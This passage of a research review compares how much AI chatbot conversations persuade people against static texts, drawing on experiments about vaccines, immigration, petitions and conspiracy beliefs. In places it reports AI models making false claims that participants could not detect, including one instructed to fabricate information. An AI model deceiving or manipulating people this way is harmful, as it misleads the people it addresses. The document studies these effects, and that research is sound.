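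Confidence in their own opinions rose significantly among people who chatted with the AI, but not among those who read its paragraphs. But when the researchers adjusted for model complexity, a statistical model with no difference between the formats fit better than one that included a difference.

### Pooling results across studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it could in principle find a difference that each study is too small to detect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. It included only studies that compared AI with human persuaders, and found almost no overall difference between the two.

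The paper also tested whether AI did better relative to humans in conversations or in single messages. In a simple comparison, AI's performance relative to humans was 0.048 standard deviations worse in single messages than in conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.200 worse to 0.101 better. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is about 1 point worse, with a range from 4 points worse to 2 points better. After adjustment for the AI model and the subject, the disadvantage of single messages grew to 0.494 standard deviations, or about 10 points, and became statistically significant.

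The meta-analysis measures the AI's advantage over a human in the same format, so neither figure shows how much more a conversation persuades than a message. If an AI message moved people by 6 points and a human message by 5, while an AI conversation moved them by 10 and a human conversation by 9, the AI's advantage would be 1 point in both formats. The meta-analysis would find no difference between the formats, even though conversation was much more persuasive.

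Even a meta-analysis of the right quantity would have trouble separating the effect of format from other differences between studies, including possible differences between their participants. In Hölbling and colleagues' data, no model argued about the same subject in both formats. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 all come from single messages, those for Claude models all come from conversations, and GPT-4 wrote single messages about health but had conversations about politics. The adjusted estimate therefore depends on assuming, for example, that the gap between health and politics is the same for every model.

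The adjusted model also estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better against humans than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe. It fits six numbers to 12 estimates, and the researchers warn that it may overfit, meaning that it may reflect chance features of these particular studies. The paper's description of the studies lists seven estimates for single messages and five for conversations, but its analysis of format uses eight and four. With so few estimates, moving one to the other group could change the result noticeably.

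The meta-analysis also combines different outcomes. Two of its single-message estimates come from a study in which people rated how effective vaccination messages seemed, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's view had changed. These estimates are closer to a rater's judgments than to the opinion shifts measured in most of the other studies.

A study avoids these problems if it randomly assigns people to read a message from a model or talk with the same model, on the same issues. Hackenburg and colleagues' two comparisons from 2025 did this, so they are better evidence about format than the pooled estimate, although the meta-analysis covers more studies.

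### Newer models

The most capable model in these three studies was GPT-4.5, and AI systems have improved considerably since. Larger experiments have tested newer models, but the main ones had no group that read a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments were among these, and their AI conversations moved people by about 14 points. If a single message still had two thirds of that effect, it would move readers by about 9 points. That projection relies on a ratio from older models, which could have changed in either direction. The 2025 preprint suggests that conversation may gain more than single messages do as models grow, which would lower the ratio. Costello and colleagues and Alavi and colleagues did include readers in 2026, but gave them tailored or matched texts, which answers a different question.

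Another 2026 study raises doubts about whether results from comparing how formats affect opinions would also hold for actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the two experiments, the AI conversations increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat.

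The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give plenty of information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

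The researchers warn that earlier findings about opinions, including comparisons of conversations with static messages, may therefore be a poor guide to behavior. Their evidence for this is limited, because correlations across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 8 in the second are very imprecise. The 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. But the researchers plausibly suggest that information may change the minds of people who don't already support a petition, while existing supporters mainly need a push to act. The effects on opinions were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on signing among people who had.

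Conversation's advantage over a single message could shrink when the outcome is an action, if that advantage comes mainly from supplying more information. It could also grow, because an AI in a conversation can ask for a commitment and respond to an excuse. The petition experiments can't show which, because they had no group that read a message.

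## Experiments that gave readers the same arguments or a strong written text

A 200-word message may persuade less than a conversation simply because it is short. Some researchers instead gave readers the same arguments the chatbot used or a full-length document written by professionals. If conversation still persuades more than these texts, the back-and-forth probably explains part of the difference.

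### The chatbot's arguments in writing

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot can make people's political views more moderate. In his second experiment, in August 2025, American adults rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the country should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. The aim was to move people from either side toward the midpoint, labeled "in between."

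Some participants chatted with GPT-4o, which knew their starting opinion and had a list of arguments to use. Others chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who saw the same list and earned a $1 bonus for changing the partner's opinion. The rest read the list itself, which is about 550 words long and has five arguments for immigration and five for reducing it, most with statistics.

Readers saw all ten arguments that Walter gave the chatbot. The median AI conversation contained four of them, and the median human conversation contained two. The experiment therefore matched the arguments available to each format, but readers usually saw more of them.

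Readers moved 0.243 steps closer to the middle, compared with 0.144 steps for people who chatted with the AI and 0.095 steps for people who chatted with a human. One step equals 16.7 points on a 100-point scale, so these changes are about 4.1, 2.4 and 1.6 points. The change after human conversations was not statistically significant.

Walter reports in the abstract that all three formats reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points. That figure makes sense only as a share of the distance people started from the middle. In the human conversations, the persuaders started 1.87 steps away on average. If everyone else started equally far away, the reductions were 13% for readers, 8% for people who chatted with the AI and 5% for people who chatted with a human. Treating the 10 as equivalent to 10 points on another study's 100-point scale would overstate Walter's effects several times over.

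Even these smaller numbers may be too high. Walter excluded everyone who first answered "in between", because the persuaders could not have moderated their views any further. Everyone left had started away from the middle, so regression to the mean would have moderated their answers somewhat even if they had read nothing. The experiment had no untreated group to measure this effect.

Two other groups in the paper give a rough idea of how far people drift toward the middle when nobody is trying to moderate them. In Walter's first experiment, on American support for Ukraine, a control group of 418 people chatted with a bot instructed to strengthen their existing opinions. Of these, 9.1% moved toward the middle and 6.7% moved away, a net drift of only about 0.02 steps if most moved by a single step. The bot's instructions probably held back some of the drift. The second group, the persuaders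 themselves, moved 0.12 steps toward the middle. That figure is probably too high, because they had read the whole list and argued with an opponent.

If drift was 0.02 steps, the reduction was about 12% for readers and 7% for people who chatted with the AI. If drift was 0.12 steps, the reductions were about 7% and 1%, respectively.

This problem affects the comparison between the formats less, because drift adds about the same amount to each. Readers moved 0.099 steps (1.7 points out of 100) further than people who chatted with the AI. The 95% interval, calculated from the standard errors of the two changes, runs from 1.2 points in favor of the conversation to 4.5 points in favor of the text. The data don't establish Walter's conclusion that the AI performed on par with the text, but they do rule out the 3-point lead for conversation that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. They don't rule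 out a proportional lead, because if the conversation moved people by only 2.4 points, a 41% lead over the text would be 0.7 points.

One of Walter's analyses favors the text more strongly. After adjusting for people's starting positions and other characteristics, he estimates that readers ended 0.125 steps closer to the middle than people who chatted with the AI (p = 0.041). But the analysis also adjusts for how much people said they had learned, which the format may have affected, and he did not correct the p-value for his other comparisons.

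Participants enjoyed the AI chat more than either alternative and felt that it dealt better with their individual concerns. They still did not change their views more than the readers did, which counts against the idea that being answered is what persuades. Across all three formats, people changed their views more if they reported learning something new, reinterpreting something they already knew, or trusting the source. Once Walter took these into account, enjoying the experience and feeling that it addressed their concerns did not predict how much people changed their views. Participants reported all of this after the persuasion, so changing their minds may have led them to trust the source and feel that they had learned something.

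The relationship with learning also has opposite signs in two of Walter's tables, most likely because one of them uses the share of the information people already knew, which was how he worded the question in his first experiment.

Walter's experiment gave readers both sides of the question, including five arguments for the view they already held, and measured success by how much they moderated their views. Most persuasion studies, and the worry about raters, concern text that argues for one side. Such a text could do better or worse against a conversation than Walter's did.

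### Official vaccine information against a chatbot

A vaccine trial compared chatbot conversations with another kind of strong text, the material that governments already give to the public. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, but who had not had it as far as the parent knew. The parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within a year. Their average rating at the start was 27, according to *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a summary on the medical news site ReachMD.

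One group saw no message. Another read HPV information from their own government, which was 589 to 680 words long. The other two groups talked with GPT-4o, which had been told to encourage vaccination and told each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its default style for one group, and used a conversational tone and at most three sentences per message for the other. Parents had to spend at least three minutes with the text or the chatbot.

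The table gives the effects on intention compared with no message, in standard deviations. The figures for 15 days come from ReachMD.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | no significant effect |

The materials raised intention by 13.5 points immediately, which implies an increase of about 12 points for the default chatbot. The conversational chatbot raised it by about 5 points less than the materials did. The materials' effect was therefore about 1.1 times the default chatbot's and 1.6 times the conversational chatbot's, so on these estimates the parents who only read were at least as persuaded as those who talked to a chatbot.

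The tie with the default chatbot is approximate. If the direct comparison is about as precise as the comparisons with the control group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 points in the chatbot's favor to 6 points in favor of the materials. A 3-point lead for conversation is barely compatible with that interval, and a 41% lead, which would be more than 5 points here, falls outside it.

The parents who talked with the default chatbot also spent more time than those who read the materials. They averaged 307 seconds, about 70 seconds longer, in the team's preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes 930 parents. ReachMD reports that the default chatbot wrote 821 words on average and the conversational one 373. The conversational chatbot was designed to feel more like talking with a person, but it wrote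 less and persuaded less. This fits the idea that the amount of argument matters more than the back-and-forth, but the two chatbots also differed in tone.

Hackenburg and colleagues left open whether opinions formed in conversation last longer than opinions formed by reading. In this trial's follow-ups, they didn't. After 45 days the materials still had an effect of 5.9 points, or 44% of the original, while neither chatbot group differed significantly from parents who had seen nothing. That alone doesn't show that the materials beat the chatbots, but in the preprint's direct comparison, the conversational chatbot was 5.6 points behind the materials at that point (p < 0.05).

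The conversational chatbot's small remaining effect at 15 days deserves little weight. It appears in the published version but not in the preprint, and the chatbot that was more persuasive on the day of the experiment showed no such effect.

No group reported more vaccinations than the control group at 15 or 45 days. According to the preprint, neither the materials nor the chatbots led more parents to click through to a pharmacy's appointment page. A parent who has changed her mind still has to find a doctor and the time to go, and 45 days may be too short for that. Sehgal and colleagues cite a trial in Chinese schools in which parents who had two weeks' access to a GPT-4 chatbot were almost four times as likely to book or get the vaccine for their daughters. The control group in that trial got nothing, so the trial can't show whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

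The trial compared a chatbot with existing information, and the two differed in several ways at once. Public health agencies wrote the existing materials, and some parents trust those agencies more than a chatbot while others trust them less. Professionals had also had time to decide what to include. A single response that GPT-4o wrote on the spot might have persuaded less than the government's page, so the ratios of 1.1 and 1.6 don't carry over directly to AI-written messages.

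In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), an account from the researchers' own university, Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on an official web page. The materials may therefore look stronger in the trial than they are in ordinary life. This matters to a health agency, but much less to someone studying raters, who are paid to read what is in front of them.

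Another HPV trial, Xu and colleagues' *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, compared conversations with GPT-4 Turbo against a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Sehgal and colleagues report that parents who talked with the AI ended 4 points higher in their intention to vaccinate sons and 3.5 points higher for daughters. However, parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, while conversations with the AI lasted an average of twelve minutes. The trial therefore supports an advantage for a twelve-minute conversation over a quick look at a brochure, but it can't separate the effect of the AI's replies from the effect of the extra time.

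Analyses of the conversations in Walter's study and in Sehgal and colleagues' HPV chats both linked more argument to less persuasion. In Walter's AI chats, each additional argument went with 0.1 steps less movement toward the middle. In the HPV chats, heavier use of evidence went with lower intention to vaccinate. Walter suggests that the AI argued too much and that its later arguments added little. Sehgal and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for their result: reluctant parents steer the chatbot toward more evidence. A person who keeps objecting will hear more arguments and is also less likely to be persuaded. Neither study randomly assigned the number of arguments, so this explanation is enough to account for both patterns.

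### An essay, a chatbot and a game with the same facts

Alavi and colleagues came closest to holding the content constant. Besides their matched essays and chatbot on recycling and public transit, they tested a text-based game built from the same facts. The player might be an adviser in a city about to vote on its transportation plan, and the facts come up in the story as the player chooses what to do next.

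The experiment had 43 participants, of whom 14 read an essay, 14 used the chatbot and 15 played the game. A comparison between two groups of 14 has 80% power to detect only differences of slightly more than one standard deviation, far larger than those in most persuasion experiments.

After the session, participants said whether the topic had become more important to them, less important, or neither. They answered similar questions about their belief that recycling or transit works and their intention to act.

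| Share who reported an increase | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the topic | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Belief that it is effective | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |

Only the difference in importance was significant. About 11 of 14 chatbot users said transit mattered more to them, compared with 4 of 14 readers. Because the gap is large and both groups got the same facts, this is the best evidence in this group of studies that the exchange itself adds something. But participants judged afterward how much they had changed. Someone who has just spent ten minutes telling a chatbot about her commute may well say that transit matters more to her now, whether or not her view has changed. The study had no control group to show how many people would have said so after any pleasant conversation about transit.

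On a quiz of five factual questions the next day, chatbot users got 2.93 right on average, players of the game 2.60 and essay readers 2.07, though none of the differences was significant. The readers rated how much they had learned at 4.07 on a five-point scale and the players at 3.30, although the players remembered slightly more. People's impressions of a text may therefore be a poor measure of its effect on them, but an experiment of this size can only suggest that.

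Exposure time is a problem here too, because the chatbot sessions averaged nearly ten minutes and readers could leave much sooner. (The paper gives their minimum as one minute in one place and three in another.) The chatbot's users may have remembered more, and felt more involved, because they spent longer on the same five facts. Most participants already recycled or took public transit regularly, which left little room for any format to raise their intention to act.

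### Chatbots before large language models

Before ChatGPT, Sacha Altay and others in France were already testing chatbots against their own scripts. These chatbots could not compose replies. The researchers collected common doubts about a subject, wrote an answer to each, and let people pick the doubts they shared.

In *Scaling up Interactive Argumentation by Providing Counterarguments with a Chatbot*, Altay and colleagues gave people the same rebuttals about genetically modified food with or without a chatbot. One group read only that scientists agree the food is safe, which improved attitudes compared with a control message. A second group saw every common objection with its rebuttal, and a third could choose the relevant objections in the chatbot. Attitudes became much more positive in both groups that had the rebuttals.

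This comparison is clean because both formats used the same words. It also suggests why a long text can match a conversation. If Ruth is worried about the price of apples and has a complete list in front of her, she can find the entry on prices herself. But a scripted chatbot can't compose an answer about her brother's pears, as GPT-4o can, so the GM food result doesn't measure the effect of that ability.

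The same group's better-known study had a weaker comparison. In *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact*, Altay, Hacquin and colleagues (2021) tested a chatbot that answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines, in an experiment with 701 French participants. According to *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from France's national research agency, CNRS, vaccine specialists had approved the answers, and the participants were younger and more educated than the population.

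Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reports that among 338 chatbot users, the number of people with positive views of the vaccines rose by 37% and refusals fell by 20%. Both are relative changes, not percentage points. Changes were negligible among the 305 people in the control group, who read only a brief paragraph. Chatbot users had access to a large set of expert answers that the control group never saw, so the difference could come entirely from the extra information.

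### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the experiments from this section and the three from the previous one that compared reading with conversation. The last column gives the static-to-conversation ratio where it can be calculated.

| Study | What readers got | Model in the conversation | Participants | Text against conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues 2025, first experiment | 200-word AI message | GPT-4o | UK adults (76,977 across three experiments) | 6.1 to 7.2 against 9.0 to 10.1 points | 0.67 to 0.71 |
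| Hackenburg and colleagues 2025, third experiment | 200-word AI message | GPT-4.5 | UK adults, as above | 6.9 against 10.5 points | 0.66 |
| Argyle and colleagues | AI message, generic or microtargeted | GPT-4 | 1,862 and 1,819 Americans | Mostly 2.5 to 4 points in both | About 1, imprecise |
| Havin and Kleinman | One AI paragraph per question | GPT-4 | 100 Hebrew speakers with an AI partner | 18.4% against 19.2% of answers changed | No control group |
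| Walter, second experiment | The chatbot's list of arguments | GPT-4o | 564 Americans | 4.1 against 2.4 points toward the middle | No control group (1.7 if drift was zero) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Government health information | GPT-4o | 1,297 parents in three countries | 0.53 against 0.48 and 0.33 standard deviations | 1.1 and 1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Government brochure, one-minute minimum | GPT-4 Turbo | American parents | Conversation 3.5 to 4 points ahead | No untreated group |
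| Alavi and colleagues | Essay with the same five facts | Language model with the same facts | 28 (essay and chatbot) | 29% against 79% said the topic now mattered more | No control group |
| Altay and colleagues, GM food | All the chatbot's rebuttals at once | Scripted | – | Much more positive attitudes in both | – |
| Altay and colleagues, COVID-19 | Brief paragraph | Scripted | 643 in France | Negligible change against a 37% rise in positive views | Near zero |

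Conversation was clearly more persuasive than written text when the text was a 200-word message, a brief paragraph, or a brochure that people could put down after a minute. When the text was several hundred words long and people spent minutes on it, or when it contained everything the chatbot could say, it persuaded people about as much as conversation did. In the HPV trial, the text persuaded people more than the terser chatbot did. The simplest explanation is that much of conversation's advantage comes from delivering more arguments and keeping people's attention on them for longer.

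Two studies don't fit this explanation well. Argyle and colleagues' short messages were about as persuasive as six-turn conversations, perhaps because the conversations lasted only a few minutes. Alavi and colleagues' chatbot seemed to make a topic matter more to people than an essay with the same facts did, although the evidence is 28 people's own reports of how they changed.

The explanation also rests on comparing experiments that differ in much more than the text. The strong texts came from a government or a researcher's list, while the weak ones mostly came from a language model. The topics range from vaccines to immigration, and the outcomes include intention to vaccinate, movement toward the middle of a scale, and a change of opinion in one direction. The conversations that were compared with strong texts were also short. Parents in the HPV trial spent about five minutes with the default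 chatbot, and Walter's earlier experiment with the same setup allowed six, compared with the nine minutes people spent with the AI in Britain. A longer conversation, or one with a more capable model, might have been more persuasive than the government's page.

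## What back-and-forth adds

A conversation could change minds better than a single message for several reasons. It usually contains more facts and holds people's attention for longer. The AI can answer what the person says, and having to reply may make the person think harder. People may also argue less with a machine than with another person. Only the reasons that also apply to a single written response matter for someone who reads and rates one output.

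### More information

Ruth's 200-word message made three points about the insecticide, and a seven-turn conversation has room for many more. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues suggested three ways extra claims could persuade, all consistent with their data. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may make it more likely that a person meets the argument she is most open to, or she may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong.

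The main evidence comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. They compared eight randomly assigned sets of instructions for the AI, such as to tell stories or to provide facts. The instruction to provide facts produced the most claims and the largest effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for an AI told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across all eight sets, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

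In a second analysis, the researchers predicted the average number of claims for every combination of AI model, training, instructions and personalization. These predictions accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the combinations, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. The 44% doesn't describe differences between people, which mostly come from the views they started with.

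Extra claims can't explain all of conversation's lead over a single message. At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need about 10 more claims than a message to produce the 2.94-point lead with GPT-4o, and 12 more to produce the 3.60-point lead with GPT-4.5. Using the ends of the interval for the slope, the range is 8 to 16. But the researchers found about 467,000 claims in about 91,000 conversations, or roughly five per conversation.

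The larger models made more claims than that average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when instructed to provide facts, but fewer than 10 with any other instructions. If the eight sets of instructions were used equally often, it averaged about a dozen at most, and a single message would also have contained some claims. At this slope, information probably explains only part of the lead.

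The slope also can't prove that claims cause persuasion, because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. An AI told to provide facts may also sound more confident, write longer replies and come to the point sooner. The instruction to draw out the other person's views first, which did poorly, delays the arguments as well as reducing their number. Confidence, length or timing could therefore explain some or all of the slope.

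The 2026 experiments came closer to a direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues first had AI models compete with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. The humans included crowd workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win cash prizes. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the crowd workers by 8.2.

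Then 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI, read their own transcripts alongside how much each partner's opinion had changed, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching raised their persuasive effect by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also slowed the AI down. The constrained version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote 55 words on average, much like a debater, while the unconstrained version took less than a second and wrote 294 words. The constraint cut claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and the persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to 10. The constrained AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in the debaters' favor to 1.6 points in the AI's.

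Participants' ratings of their partner also fell. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

Cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduced the effect by 4.2 points, or only about 0.17 points per claim, which suggests that each extra claim adds less than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, that amount is about 2.6 points, since going from 37 to 12 is 1.6 halvings. Conversation's lead over a single message in 2025 would then require only 2.2 to 2.6 times as many claims, such as seven or eight against three, which is quite plausible for those conversations. However, this calculation attributes the whole 4.2 points to claims, although the constrained AI was also slower and wrote less.

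The coached debaters don't fit the pattern. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The constrained AI made 12. It should have been more persuasive than the debaters by 2.2 points on the straight-line slope, or 3.6 on the doubling rule, but they tied. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims across all the conversations, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (p = 0.07). The debaters evidently persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or tailored them to the person.

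Claims don't have to be true to be associated with persuasion. Across the 13 conditions, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones, as the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. But making false claims doesn't seem to increase persuasion. In 2025 the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to provide facts.

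This mechanism can operate fully within a single output. The constrained AI made 12 claims in about 350 words, an ordinary length for a response to a serious question. The unconstrained AI averaged nearly six claims per reply, so one 294-word reply contains more claims than the coached debaters made in a whole conversation.

### Answers to the person's own objections

Conversation could help an AI persuade someone in two ways. Personalization means that the AI knows something about the person before it writes, and responsiveness means that it replies to what the person has just said. When Ruth says that her brother grows pears, for example, the AI can talk about pears. A single text can be personalized, but it can't respond to an objection that Ruth thinks of while she is reading it.

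Personalization adds little. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions of it. They put the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the AI's instructions, trained models on conversations that came with personal data, and used a reward model to pick replies based on such data. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%, and no version added more than 1 point.

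Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, where 813 people in China talked about genetically modified food with a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek-V3. Giving the chatbot only a person's demographic details, or only their beliefs about the risks, made no significant difference. Giving it both added 0.19 steps on a seven-point scale, or about 3 points out of 100. The p-value for that result was 0.031, which would not be significant after the usual correction for the study's three comparisons.

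These experiments measure what the AI gains from knowing about a person before a conversation in which it will hear from them anyway. They don't show that responsiveness adds little, because the AI in the comparison groups could respond too. Every participant in the Chinese study began by telling the chatbot what worried them, and even the chatbot without personal data answered those worries.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggest in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs may have failed because the evidence was neither compelling enough nor tailored to the believer. In their experiment, 2,190 believers talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each found convincing, and their belief fell by about 20%. This shows that tailored evidence can work, but not that it has to come in a conversation.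 In the same team's 2026 experiment, a single tailored message had most of the conversation's effect.

Making a point of listening doesn't seem to make people much more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 expert experiments, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview about a study of GPT-4, reports that the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the participant, but the AI made more arguments and wrote four times as many sentences. The interview attributes much of the AI's persuasiveness to concrete help, such as naming vegan brands.

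An objection can also prompt a model to argue more. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's advice on a business case. The harder they challenged it, the harder it defended its original answer. So if Ruth objects in a conversation, she may get another few hundred words in favor of the ban, and the gain from having her objection answered may come partly from the extra information.

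The debaters' success with few claims is the best evidence that fitting the argument to the person matters, but it is indirect. The debaters were human, and nobody has separated the effect of their choice of arguments from the effect of their replies. A model can tailor a single output if it has information about the reader, and it can answer common objections in advance. It can't answer a personal objection, such as the one about the brother's pears, unless somebody has mentioned it.

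### Deeper thought

Argyle and colleagues tested the elaboration likelihood model, a theory the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration is their term for thinking about the arguments themselves, for instance by comparing them with what one knows or looking for flaws. How much a person elaborates depends on whether she cares about the subject and has the time and knowledge to think it through.

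When people think carefully about a message, whether they change their minds depends on the quality of its arguments. When they don't, they rely on cues such as how trustworthy the source seems or how many arguments there are.

According to the theory, careful thought makes a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive. So it predicts that a conversation will persuade more than a page of text only if the conversation makes people think harder and the AI's arguments are good. For Ruth, typing her reply would have to make her work out why she doubts the cost figures, and she would then have to find the AI's answer sound.

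The experiments that found no advantage for conversation count against the theory that it persuades by making people think harder, but they don't show which step of the theory fails. Six short turns may not have made people think any harder than reading did, since a reader who wonders about the price of apples is also thinking about the argument. Or people may have thought harder and found the arguments ordinary. The motivational interview is hard for the theory to explain because it asked participants to do the most thinking for themselves and often persuaded least. But it also gave them no new arguments, so it tested only the effect of reflection without evidence.

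In their 2026 follow-up on durability, Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less chance to evaluate its claims than the humans' short, slow ones did. If so, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effect would fade faster. Five to ten months later, the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%. The human figure is very uncertain, because its 95% interval includes an effect of 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original. The data therefore don't show that the AI kept a larger share of its effect, but they give no sign that its effect faded faster.

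The theory also offers a less flattering explanation, that claims persuade because people use the number of arguments as a cue. If so, a long list works best on readers who don't check it. Participants' failure to notice false claims fits this explanation, though they may have lacked the knowledge to notice them.

Neither route needs a partner. A person can think hard about a page, or be impressed by its length, without writing anything back.

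### Less arguing back

Conversation may persuade by making people argue. A rival explanation is that AI persuades because people don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view, so only the belief about the partner differed. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

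Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Someone who disagrees with a friend defends her own view because she wants to win the friend over. With an AI that motive is weaker, so she is more open to the other side.

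This can be reconciled with the elaboration likelihood model, because arguing back is a form of elaboration that produces reasons to keep one's view. A conversation may make people think harder and still persuade them less if most of the thinking goes into defending what they already believed.

Tomaino compares two kinds of conversation, so the result helps explain why an AI might persuade better than a human in a chat, but not why a chat might persuade better than a page of text. It probably explains only part of the AI's lead in the expert experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. Participants may have guessed, though. They rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the unconstrained one, and it was 4.2 points less persuasive. Some of that drop could have come from people arguing back more when they thought their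 partner was human.

A reader can argue with a page only silently, if she argues at all. She can stop and reread, which gives her more chance to object than a fast chat does. But she has nobody to win over, so the motive that Tomaino describes is missing here too. Knowing that an AI wrote the text doesn't seem to put people on their guard, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that research on labeling has not found messages marked as AI-generated to be any less persuasive. People can therefore be slow to argue back with a single output as well as in a conversation.

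### Time, turns and the first reply

People spend longer on a conversation than on a single message, and the extra time might itself help persuade them. But participants who talked to the constrained AI changed their minds less than those who talked to the unconstrained one, even though they waited nearly ten minutes in total for its replies. The conversations were about equally long, at 6.4 and 6.5 turns, so the difference must have come from what the replies contained or how they arrived. Time spent waiting probably has much less effect than time spent reading arguments.

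If later turns add little, reading one response is close to having the whole conversation. The best evidence would be people's opinions after each reply, but the large persuasion experiments measured opinions only before and after the conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) comes nearest. In that study, 480 people in Japan talked with GPT-4.1 about eating regular or balanced meals, with five turns of persuasion each. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and rated whether they had accepted the persuasion by the time of each message they sent.

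Among the 120 people who talked with one AI persuader, acceptance was higher at the second turn than at the first. The differences between the third and fourth turns and between the fourth and fifth were not significant. This suggests that most of the change came early, but the first rating came after the AI's opening message, so that message's share of the total change can't be calculated. People also gave these ratings from memory, and someone who ended up convinced may remember having been partly convinced all along.

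The study's before-and-after measure compares how often people said beforehand that they ate three meals a day with how often they said afterwards that they would like to. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so part of the measured change has nothing to do with persuasion.

Other participants had a second AI in the chat, which played a fellow listener and announced at the third turn that it was convinced. The participants' own acceptance jumped at that turn. When the second AI stayed unconvinced throughout, participants changed less than those who had no second AI. Later turns can therefore still matter when something new happens in them. A written response can't include a companion who becomes convinced in front of the reader, though it can report that other people changed their minds.

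In the 2026 conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message had 79% of the full conversation's effect. Because that message is much like the opening reply of a conversation, the result gives a rough, indirect estimate of the first reply's share of the effect.

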